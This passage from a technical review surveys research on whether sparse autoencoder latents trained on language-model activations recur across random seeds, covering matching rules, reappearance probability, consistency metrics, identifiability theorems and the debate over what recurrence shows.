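# Which sparse dictionary latents recur across training seeds, and what recurrence shows

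## What it means for a dictionary latent to be stable across seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, most often a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Training starts from random weights, which partly determine the result. When a researcher trains two SAEs on the same signals and changes only the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights), some of the learned parts appear in both SAEs and others in only one. A part is stable if it appears in nearly every run. Defining stability exactly requires the equations of the SAE, a rule for matching parts between SAEs, and a decision about how many runs count as nearly every run.

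### Activations, dictionaries and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, this vector has 768 entries. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, or from the output of a layer's feedforward block (MLP).

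Individual neurons are a poor unit for interpretation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the SAE as the alternative that emerged once neurons had proved insufficient. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a list far longer than the vector itself. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

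$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into a long vector $z$ of nonnegative numbers, many of them zero. The decoder, on the right, turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, the weighted sum $\hat{h} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$. Latent $i$ consists of the encoder row that determines which activation vectors it responds to, the decoder direction $d_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction, and its activation $z_i$ on a given token. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions. A typical dictionary for GPT-2 small has 16,384 directions, of which 64 are active on any one token.

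*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "feature" only for the concept that a latent may represent. Each latent is a set of weights inside one SAE, so strictly speaking, two SAEs can share a feature but not a latent. "Shared latent" is shorthand for a latent with a counterpart in the other SAE.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss of the form

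$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes $z$ that are too active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity. SAE designs differ mainly in how they make $z$ sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the L1 penalty, the sum of all activations, as $S(z)$. The L1 penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

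*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured activation shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the sizes of the activations. The activations tended to grow in ReLU SAEs, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. This matters for any comparison of activation magnitudes, because the same value can reflect a different amount of shrinkage in each design.

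Two common variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit of $k$ to the average over a batch of tokens so that some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. TopK training can leave dead latents, which never activate. Researchers usually add an auxiliary loss term that trains these latents on the error that remains after the active latents' reconstruction.

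### Why runs need matching before comparison

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. If the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder are shuffled in the same way, the SAE still computes the same function and contains the same directions, but latent 12 may now be latent 9,041. Comparing the old and new weight matrices entry by entry would show almost no similarity. Independently trained SAEs have the same problem, since nothing in training assigns a given concept to a given index.

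ReLU networks have a second symmetry. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Standard training removes this freedom by holding every decoder direction at length one. The remaining task is to match each latent in one SAE with its counterpart in the other.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which equals their dot product when both have length one. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The comparison can use either encoder rows or decoder directions, and the two may give different results. According to the forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed decoder directions as the better identifier, because encoder weights both detect a feature and limit interference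 from other features, whereas the decoder direction determines the latent's effect on everything downstream. Leask and colleagues add that decoder cosines take little compute. Using two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, they also compared decoder cosine with the similarity of the latents' activations, and found that the two measures track each other closely above a decoder cosine of 0.5 (a coefficient of determination of 0.87).

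### Shared latents: matching on encoder and decoder

Paulo and Belrose compare SAEs two at a time. In their main pair, each SAE has 32,768 latents and encodes activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

They pair the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning the members of one set to the members of another so that the total score is as high as possible. Each latent gets exactly one partner. They run the algorithm twice, once on the cosines of the encoder rows and once on the cosines of the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it passes both parts of a test:

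- the encoder matching and the decoder matching give it the same partner;
- its cosine with that partner is above 0.7 in both matchings.

A latent is unpaired if either its encoder cosine or its decoder cosine is too low, or if the two matchings give it different partners. Suppose both matchings pair latent 5 of one SAE with latent 88 of another, with a decoder cosine of 0.83 and an encoder cosine of 0.64. Latent 5 is unpaired because the encoder cosine is too low. It is also unpaired if both cosines are 0.8 but the encoder matching gives latent 88 and the decoder matching gives latent 90. Paulo and Belrose say they required both conditions to be conservative.

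The 0.7 threshold is a convention that was chosen empirically rather than derived from theory, and it suits only some SAEs. EleutherAI explained in an earlier blog post on the same work that this value excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Leask and colleagues had also used 0.7 when they inserted latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one and recorded whether the reconstruction improved. Latents with no neighbour above 0.7 in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, which suggests that they added new information. Latents with a closer neighbour tended to harm it, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for a Google model, they chose 0.4 after the same kind of exploratory analysis.

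A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also fairly loose. Two directions at the threshold are about 46 degrees apart, and one accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. They are still much closer than random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions, whose cosines are far below 0.7.

### Reappearance probability: counting recurrences over many runs

Comparing two runs shows only whether each latent in one run recurs in the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) wanted a graded measure for each latent, so for the main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents each. They picked one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95.

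Their matching rule uses decoder directions alone. Latent $i$ of the anchor has a match in another SAE if any direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The estimated reappearance probability is the share of other SAEs that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}, \qquad N = 95.$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction in the anchor, $d_j^{(s)}$ runs over all the decoder directions in SAE $s$, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise.

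Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. "Run-specific" is a more exact name for the second kind, since the measurement records only that the latent is absent from other runs. Three latents show how the rule works:

| Matches in the 95 other SAEs | Reappearance probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0.98 | stable |
| 50 | 0.53 | neither |
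| 3 | 0.03 | run-specific |

With 95 comparisons, a stable latent needs at least 91 matches and a run-specific latent can have at most 4. Latents with 5 to 90 matches are in neither group, and most analyses that compare stable and run-specific latents leave them out.

In the main setting, Gerasimov and colleagues count 52% of latents as stable and 10% as run-specific, which leaves 38% with neither label. Because matches are counted with a yes-or-no cutoff at a cosine of 0.7, a latent with $\hat{p}_i = 0.53$ might have a near-identical counterpart in about half of the runs and nothing similar in the rest, or it might have a moderately similar counterpart in every run, with a cosine slightly above 0.7 in some and slightly below it in others. The reappearance probability is the same in both cases. Similarly, a latent whose best cosine is 0.65 in all 95 runs gets a score of zero, even though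 every run contains a moderately similar direction.

Whether a latent counts as stable or run-specific therefore depends on the cosine threshold and the probability cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cosine threshold, the stable share fell and the run-specific share rose in every SAE design they tried, although the ranking of the designs stayed the same. They list both choices among their limitations, saying that reasonable changes preserve the broad patterns but alter the exact size and membership of each group.

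Whether a latent counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same decoder rule and 0.7 threshold but train only three SAEs per setting. They call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it has a match in neither, and they leave it unlabeled if it has a match in only one. If the runs are independent, a latent with a true reappearance probability of one half has a one in four chance of being labeled stable and the same chance of being labeled unstable. With 95 comparisons, the chance of either label is practically nil. Some of the latents that Lim and colleagues call stable would therefore fall in the middle group of the larger study. When they repeated one setting with five SAEs, their main result, that statistics from a single run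 can predict the label, was slightly stronger.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether a threshold of 0.7 suits every SAE. At $k = 256$, only 1.0–4.4% of latents had a match at that threshold. When they instead calibrated the threshold against chance similarity in each dictionary, the share rose to 12.6–15%. That is still far below the shares at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, so the fixed threshold explains some of the gap but not most of it.

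### Two modes, and two ways of pairing

Paulo and Belrose found two modes in the cosines of their matched pairs, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little relation. A cut-off between the two groups is therefore less arbitrary than it would be if all degrees of similarity were equally common. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. In one close pair, with a cosine of 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a distant pair, with a cosine of 0.27, one latent responds to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its assigned partner responds to punctuation marks and short connecting words.

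Gerasimov and colleagues found two modes in a different quantity, the reappearance probability. Many latents recur in nearly every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and the mean is about 0.75. They write that relatively few latents lie in the middle, which seems at odds with the 38% that get no label. This is probably because the upper mode is broad and extends below the 0.95 cut-off. Their analysis of written explanations, which covers only latents whose explanations scored well, includes 6,547 latents at or above 0.95 and 1,053 between 0.90 and 0.95. It also includes 1,020 below 0.05 and 220 between 0.05 and 0.10. A fair number of unlabelled latents are therefore nearly stable, and far fewer latents lie near the lower cut-off than near the upper one.

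The choice of pairing method matters little. The Hungarian algorithm gives each latent one partner, whereas the rule of Gerasimov and colleagues takes the nearest neighbour and lets several latents match the same one. Suppose latents 1 and 2 of one SAE both lie close to latent 7 of the other, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, and close to nothing else. The nearest-neighbour rule matches both to latent 7, while the Hungarian algorithm pairs latent 1 with latent 7 and leaves latent 2 with a distant partner. Such collisions are rare in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues ran both methods and found that the number of latents matched by both, divided by the number matched by at least one, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise report that the share of shared latents hardly changes when they use nearest neighbours. This is useful because the Hungarian algorithm takes a lot of time and memory. EleutherAI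 reports that matching two SAEs of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

The encoder condition makes a bigger difference. A latent that is shared in Paulo and Belrose's sense always has a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE, so it also has a match under the decoder-only rule, but a latent with a decoder-only match is not always shared in their sense. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, and the models and SAE sizes also differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the strict measure alongside two looser ones, the average of each latent's highest cosine and the fraction of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7.

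### What a match in direction leaves open

All of these rules compare weights. Two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction and still be active on different tokens, as Li (2026) points out for SAEs on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. To demonstrate this, Li built a copy of an SAE that keeps every decoder direction but reassigns the encoder rows among the latents. Every latent then has a decoder match in the copy with a cosine of one, but the match responds to the wrong inputs. Removing a latent never had nearly the same effect on the image model's output as removing its match.

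Ordinary training seems to produce few mismatches of this kind in language models. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90 at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. A high decoder cosine is therefore decent evidence that two latents respond to the same text, at least in the small models they studied. They note that this does not show that the two latents play the same causal role.

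In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even between SAEs that reconstruct the activations exactly. Instead of a yes-or-no match, they propose a graded correspondence, which can match one latent partially to several counterparts.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed their SAEs the same data in the same order, so the seed changed only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect the shared order to make runs easier to match, and they did not test whether latents remain stable when the data is reshuffled. A latent that is stable by these definitions has recurred under new starting weights, with the model, text and SAE recipe held fixed.

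The definitions classify latents by recurrence alone. Stable and run-specific latents may also differ in how often and how strongly they activate, how well a written explanation can predict their activity, and how much the model's output depends on them. Such differences would not by themselves settle whether recurrence is evidence that a latent reflects the model's own structure, or only that the training procedure tends to arrive at the same answer.

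## The view that recurring latents belong to the model

An SAE's starting weights are random and carry no information about the language model. If 96 SAEs start from different weights and nearly all of them learn the same direction, that direction must come from something the runs share, and the simplest candidate is the model. On this view, a stable latent corresponds to a feature that the model has learned and that any sufficiently large and well-trained SAE will find. Run-specific latents appear when an SAE has too few latents, too little data or too poor a training run to find such a feature.

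### From universality to consistency

The idea goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper that brought SAEs to wide attention. The researchers extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. They took the appearance of similar features in separately trained models and dictionaries, a property called universality, as evidence that the features are real.

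Recurrence across dictionaries and recurrence across models support different claims. If two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same latent, that model's activations could explain the agreement. A feature found in two language models with different weights is unlikely to be an accident of either model, but it may come from text that both were trained on.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the view its most developed theoretical support. They call two dictionaries strongly consistent if reordering the directions of one and multiplying each by some nonzero number yields the other. Trained SAEs never meet this standard exactly, so Song and colleagues measure how close they come with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

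$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|.$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents in each dictionary, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of their decoder directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Despite its name, the score is an average cosine and does not use the latents' activations.

PW-MCC is an average over a whole dictionary, not the share of its latents that are stable. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.8, or that half have perfect counterparts and the other half have counterparts at 0.6. Because PW-MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine, it also matches a direction with its exact opposite. This suits the theory, in which activations can be negative, but when activations are nonnegative, latents with opposite directions change the reconstruction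 in opposite ways.

### When a dictionary has only one solution

An SAE has far more directions than the activation vector has entries, so many combinations of directions can add up to the same vector. Without a limit on how many directions are active, the activations would not determine a unique dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) to show that sparsity can make the dictionary unique.

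The theorem relies on the spark condition, which requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation vector. Suppose $k = 2$ and a dictionary contains three directions with $d_3 = d_1 + d_2$. Activating latent 3 at strength 1 then gives the same vector as activating latents 1 and 2 at strength 1, so the condition fails. The condition holds when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent.

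Suppose two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the same data exactly, using at most $k$ latents per vector. By the theorem, if the data are varied enough, the two dictionaries are identical up to order and scale. Two TopK SAEs that met these conditions would therefore learn the same latents even if they were trained from different random seeds.

Song and colleagues list three requirements for applying this to a TopK SAE. Each code must have at most $k$ active latents, which the design guarantees. The reconstruction error must be close to zero on data that include the varied set of codes. And the encoder must approximately recover a sparse code from the vector that the decoder produces from it. Exact recovery implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one code for each vector and so could not recover two different codes that decode to the same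 vector.

Real SAEs meet these requirements only loosely. The theorem's set of codes has $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ members. That is about $10^{133}$ codes for the TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$ that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, but the training data held 500 million tokens. The theorem's set is sufficient, and a smaller one might be too, but researchers cannot check from the data whether such a set is present. The reconstruction is also not exact. The TopK SAEs in the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11% of the variance unexplained.

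An exact round trip is impossible for a standard SAE whose dictionary is larger than the activation vector. The encoder multiplies the vector by one matrix before it selects the top $k$. To recover every code with two active latents, the product $W_{enc}W_{dec}$ would have to be the identity matrix of size $F$. With 16,384 latents and 768-entry vectors, that identity matrix has rank 16,384, but the product has rank at most 768. The spark condition concerns only the decoder, so it can still hold, but an exact round trip cannot be the reason. Song and colleagues require only an approximate round trip, and they treat high PW-MCC on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, without claiming a formal guarantee. This form of the theorem does not bound how far two dictionaries can differ when its requirements hold only approximately.

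### Tests with known features

Synthetic data allow a direct test of whether SAEs that agree across runs have also recovered the true features. Song and colleagues sampled a dictionary of 16 true features in eight dimensions, built 50,000 data points as sums of three features each, and trained SAEs of matching size from five seeds. The average cosine between the learned and true directions, which they call GT-MCC, reached 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, followed GT-MCC through training and ended at a similar value. This is their main reason for using agreement between runs as a proxy for how well SAEs recover the true features.

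The ReLU figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions in eight dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.29 and the matching picks the closest partners available. The TopK result is harder to dismiss, because the SAEs recovered the features even though the data fell well short of the theorem's set of codes, which has 940,800 members for this small dictionary.

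Agreement and recovery scores differ when the SAE is the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the TopK SAEs scored 0.95 on recovery but only 0.77 on agreement. Song and colleagues explain that an SAE with spare latents learns several near-copies of each true feature, and different runs settle on different copies. Part of the gap also comes from how the scores are calculated, since GT-MCC averages over the best 80 matches while PW-MCC averages over all 160 pairs. With 80 latents for 800 true features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement.

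A single SAE can be too large for some of its features and too small for others. In another experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups, made some groups much more common than others, and gave the SAE 80 latents. The number of latents per group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group, with 34% of the data, gets about 36 latents, and the rarest, with 3.4%, gets one or two. The view can therefore explain why only part of a dictionary is stable, with latents recurring where the SAE has roughly enough capacity for the features present and varying between runs where it has too little.

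One of these experiments counts against using agreement between runs to measure how well they recover the true features. Song and colleagues split 800 equally common features into 1, 10, 50 or 100 groups, with each data point drawing its features from one group. As the number of groups increased from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while recovery stayed near 0.74. The change is small, but it shows that the structure of the data can raise agreement without improving recovery.

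### Consistency in language models

The true features of language models are unknown, so Song and colleagues could measure only agreement between seeds. They trained seven SAE designs on residual-stream activations, using three seeds per design for Pythia-160M and two for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model. Four of the designs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU. The other three were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent activates and how strongly; Matryoshka SAEs, which nest BatchTopK dictionaries of increasing size; and P-anneal SAEs, which shift during training from an L1 penalty towards a penalty on the number of active latents.

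| SAE design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores are the highest PW-MCC that Song and colleagues found for each design across the configurations they tried. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored highest at $k = 20$, the smallest value tried, and the ReLU and P-anneal SAEs scored highest at the strongest penalty tried. Because the sparsest SAEs scored highest, PW-MCC could not be used to identify a best sparsity level for these designs, which Song and colleagues hope it can do.

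GPT-4.1 also rated how similar the written explanations of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of the Pythia TopK dictionary, averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 sampled pairs, but the difference is large. Latents that match closely in direction also tend to receive similar descriptions.

The high TopK scores seem to fit the theory, which applies to TopK SAEs, but TopK SAEs are not always more stable than ReLU SAEs. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 76–81% of ReLU latents were stable and under 1% were run-specific, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. Dead latents probably explain much of the reversal. Song and colleagues saw many of them in their ReLU SAEs, and each one lowers PW-MCC because nothing in training makes its direction match one in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained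 with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. Their ReLU SAEs reconstructed less well, however, with an explained variance of 0.83–0.86 against 0.89 for TopK. Both results come from small models, and it remains unclear whether TopK runs agree because of the fixed limit on active latents.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity when designing, comparing or releasing SAEs. In their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. For a one-off study with an established design, they accept that longer training may be a better use of computing time, provided the researchers list the missing check as a limitation. They also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still give plausible explanations that do not describe what the model does.

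### Four assumptions that make training runs converge

Song and colleagues' theorem covers perfect solutions but not the training process. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compare an SAE trained on all available activations with one trained on a random fraction of them. They prove that, under four assumptions, the encoder rows and decoder directions of the two SAEs converge up to reordering as the amount of data grows.

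The runs must share the same objective, meaning the same loss averaged over the same distribution of activations. The method used to select training activations can change that distribution. When Ghosh and colleagues selected for diversity by picking points far from those already chosen, the average length of the activation vectors on Gemma 2 2B rose by 29% at the smallest budget. An SAE trained on such a sample has a different objective and may well learn different directions.

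There must also be enough data for the average loss on the sample to be close to the true average for every possible setting of the weights at once. Training searches for the weights with the lowest loss on the sample, and with too little data it may find weights whose loss is low there only by chance.

Training must get close to the lowest loss that the sample allows. SAE training is not guaranteed to do this. Even if there is only one best dictionary, the random seed can cause a run to get stuck and end with a worse dictionary than another run on the same data.

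The last assumption is that the features are identifiable. Every set of weights that reaches the lowest possible loss must contain the same encoder rows and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any clearly different dictionary must have a clearly higher loss. If two different dictionaries tied for the lowest loss, two runs could find different ones, and training on more data would not make their dictionaries match.

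The proof combines the assumptions in one inequality. Let $R$ be the true average loss of a trained SAE, $R^\star$ the lowest possible value, $a_N$ the largest gap between sample loss and true loss for $N$ activations, and $\eta_N$ the amount by which training misses the sample's optimum. Then

$$R - R^\star \le 2a_N + \eta_N.$$

With enough data and successful optimisation, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. By identifiability, any dictionary at least a given distance from the best one has an excess loss above a fixed positive amount, so the trained dictionary must eventually come within that distance. The argument applies to each run separately, so it also covers two seeds trained on the same data, although Ghosh and colleagues state the theorem for different amounts of data.

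The result gives no rate of convergence. In the accompanying experiments, feature matches were still becoming more common as the data grew, long after reconstruction had levelled off. The result also depends mostly on identifiability, the assumption that there is a unique best dictionary, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Song and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which decoder directions would be unique, but it assumes exact reconstruction, so it does not establish identifiability for SAEs trained on language models.

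### From agreement back to structure

Both theorems show that runs agree if the data determine a unique dictionary and training finds it. The view depends on the converse, that runs agree only if such a dictionary exists, which the theorems do not establish. They do imply that if runs disagree, at least one condition has failed. The GPT-2 SAEs contain run-specific latents, so either some condition fails there or the data are still too few for convergence. Because both theorems concern the whole dictionary, neither shows that the stable half is the part the model determines.

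Recurrence across seeds is strong evidence that a latent represents a real feature of the model only if other latents rarely recur, a premise the argument leaves out. Suppose 95% of latents that represent a real feature recur. If only 10% of the others do, finding that a latent recurs multiplies the odds that it represents a real feature by 9.5. If 90% of the others do, the odds barely change.

This premise could fail because runs with different seeds share more than the model. They share the text, whose most common words and phrases will produce recurring patterns in almost any network's activations. A control on an untrained GPT-2, where the share of stable latents collapses, partly addresses this worry. The runs also share the SAE's design and loss, which can themselves cause the same directions to be selected every time. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions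 of greatest variance in a dataset, returns the same directions on every run as long as no two have equal variance, but this does not show that the model uses each component as a separate unit.

SAEs can fail in a similar way. Song and colleagues explain that when $k$ is smaller than the number of features present, an SAE may merge several of them into one latent. They list high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that recovery is consistent but incomplete. A merged latent could recur in every run without being one of the model's features.

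If the activations really are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, the model uses these directions as its units, and the SAE's loss is lowest exactly when its dictionary matches that list, then a dictionary on which well-trained runs converge is the model's own. The synthetic experiments satisfy the first condition by construction, which is why agreement between runs tracked recovery of the true directions so well when the SAE had the right size and sparsity. For language models, that condition is an assumption. Song and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the true dictionary requires assumptions about the ground truth beyond those that make the dictionary unique.

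### Stable latents in the next layer

If stable latents belong to the model, they should also have properties that the definition of stability does not guarantee. Gerasimov and colleagues tested one such property, whether a latent has a counterpart in the next layer's SAE. They trained 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and again required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 for a match. Stable latents were much more likely than run-specific latents to have a counterpart.

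The next layer's SAE trains on different activations, so a match between layers adds evidence that another run on the same data would not. It supports the view that recurring latents belong to the model, because a direction that continues from one layer to the next is a better candidate for something the model uses than one that appears at only one layer.

The support is limited because the two tests are so similar. Both check for a similar decoder direction in another dictionary. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, activations at neighbouring layers are closely related, and a direction that SAEs find easily at layer 7 will often be easy to find at layer 8 for the same reason. The comparison with the next layer then partly repeats the comparison between seeds on slightly changed data. Firing frequency could also contribute, because stable latents fire more often, which gives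 the next SAE more examples to learn from. Gerasimov and colleagues did not match the two groups on frequency for this test.

Even when a latent matches one in the next layer because the residual stream is additive, the match shows that the model preserves the direction through that layer's computation. It does not show whether the next layer uses the direction or only passes it along. To find out, researchers would need a measure other than decoder cosine, such as whether the two latents activate on the same tokens or whether removing the earlier one changes the later one's activity.

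## The view that each dictionary is one useful decomposition among many

Some researchers hope that SAEs will one day list every feature in a language model, which would let them check safety properties such as whether the model ever lies. Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes a single objective decomposition exists, which their experiments with seeds led them to doubt. They regard a dictionary as a practical way of dividing activation space into categories that a researcher can divide more finely, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a run-specific latent may belong to a workable decomposition that other runs did not reach, so it need not be a sign of bad training.

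### How much nine runs share

Paulo and Belrose's main pair of Pythia-160M SAEs shares 42% of its latents. A pair with about 131,000 latents per SAE, trained on a feedforward layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shares only 30%.

A latent found in one run but missing from a second might appear in a third. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more Pythia SAEs, matched all 36 pairs among the nine, and counted the latents in each SAE that had no counterpart in any other. They did the same for every smaller group of runs and averaged the results. The share of latents unique to their SAE fell from about 58% among two runs to about 35% among nine.

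If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). The actual share is 35%, so latents must differ greatly in how often they recur. If 42% is typical of all pairs of runs, the 65% of latents that recur at all do so in about two thirds of the other runs on average.

The unique share falls more and more slowly as runs are added. A plain power law, $u(n) = a\,n^{-b}$ for $n$ runs, falls towards zero, so with enough runs every latent would have a counterpart. A power law with an offset, $u(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$, levels off at $c$, the share that stays unique however many SAEs one trains. The curve with the offset fitted significantly better, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that some latents will never have a counterpart.

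Nine runs are too few to show that a latent never recurs. A latent that recurs in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of appearing in none of the other eight, so with nine runs it looks almost the same as one that cannot recur. Even with the 95 comparisons in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, it would still go undetected 38% of the time. The fit does support a large group of latents that recur rarely or not at all, and a researcher who trains only a few SAEs will see most of these once.

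### Many local optima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's nonconvex loss function. Such a loss can have many local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training that keeps reducing it approaches the same lowest value from any start.

The SAE loss is nonconvex. A trained SAE and a copy with its latents in a different order have the same loss. If the loss were convex, averaging their weights could not increase it, but the average blends each latent with an unrelated one and reconstructs badly. This argument applies to every SAE, even one whose dictionary is unique apart from order. Nonconvexity therefore allows runs to learn different latents but doesn't explain why they differ so much. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that one might have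 expected different local optima to overlap more.

They suggest that TopK makes the problem worse because it is discontinuous. When two latents nearly tie for the last of the $k$ places, a tiny change in the weights can swap one for the other, and the reconstruction jumps. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues are evidence against this being the main cause. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, since its activations jump from zero to a threshold, but its run-specific share on GPT-2 stays between 3% and 5% as more latents become active, while TopK's rises from 5% to 12%.

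Paulo and Belrose also considered feature absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for words starting with L, does not activate where a more specific latent, such as one for "lion", does. They think it is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between seeds, because fewer active latents and longer training both make absorption worse, yet both increased the overlap between seeds.

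Training runs could learn different dictionaries because they stop at different local optima, or because several dictionaries tie for the lowest loss. The identifiability assumption of Ghosh and colleagues rules out such ties. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that ruling them out requires strong assumptions about the dictionary's structure, even with noise-free data.

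*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way SAEs can violate those assumptions. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they need two latents with opposite directions to represent a feature that can point both ways along a line. Opposite directions are linearly dependent, so such a dictionary fails the spark condition that the theorem of Song and colleagues relies on.

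Only the second explanation fully supports the view that many decompositions are useful. If runs stopped at local optima of unequal quality, better training might make them converge, and the rarer dictionaries would be worse.

### Latents that split and combine

Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying dictionary size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

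Small dictionaries were incomplete. The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-latent SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 2.52 and 2.23. The same pattern held on average for the 657 latents of the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

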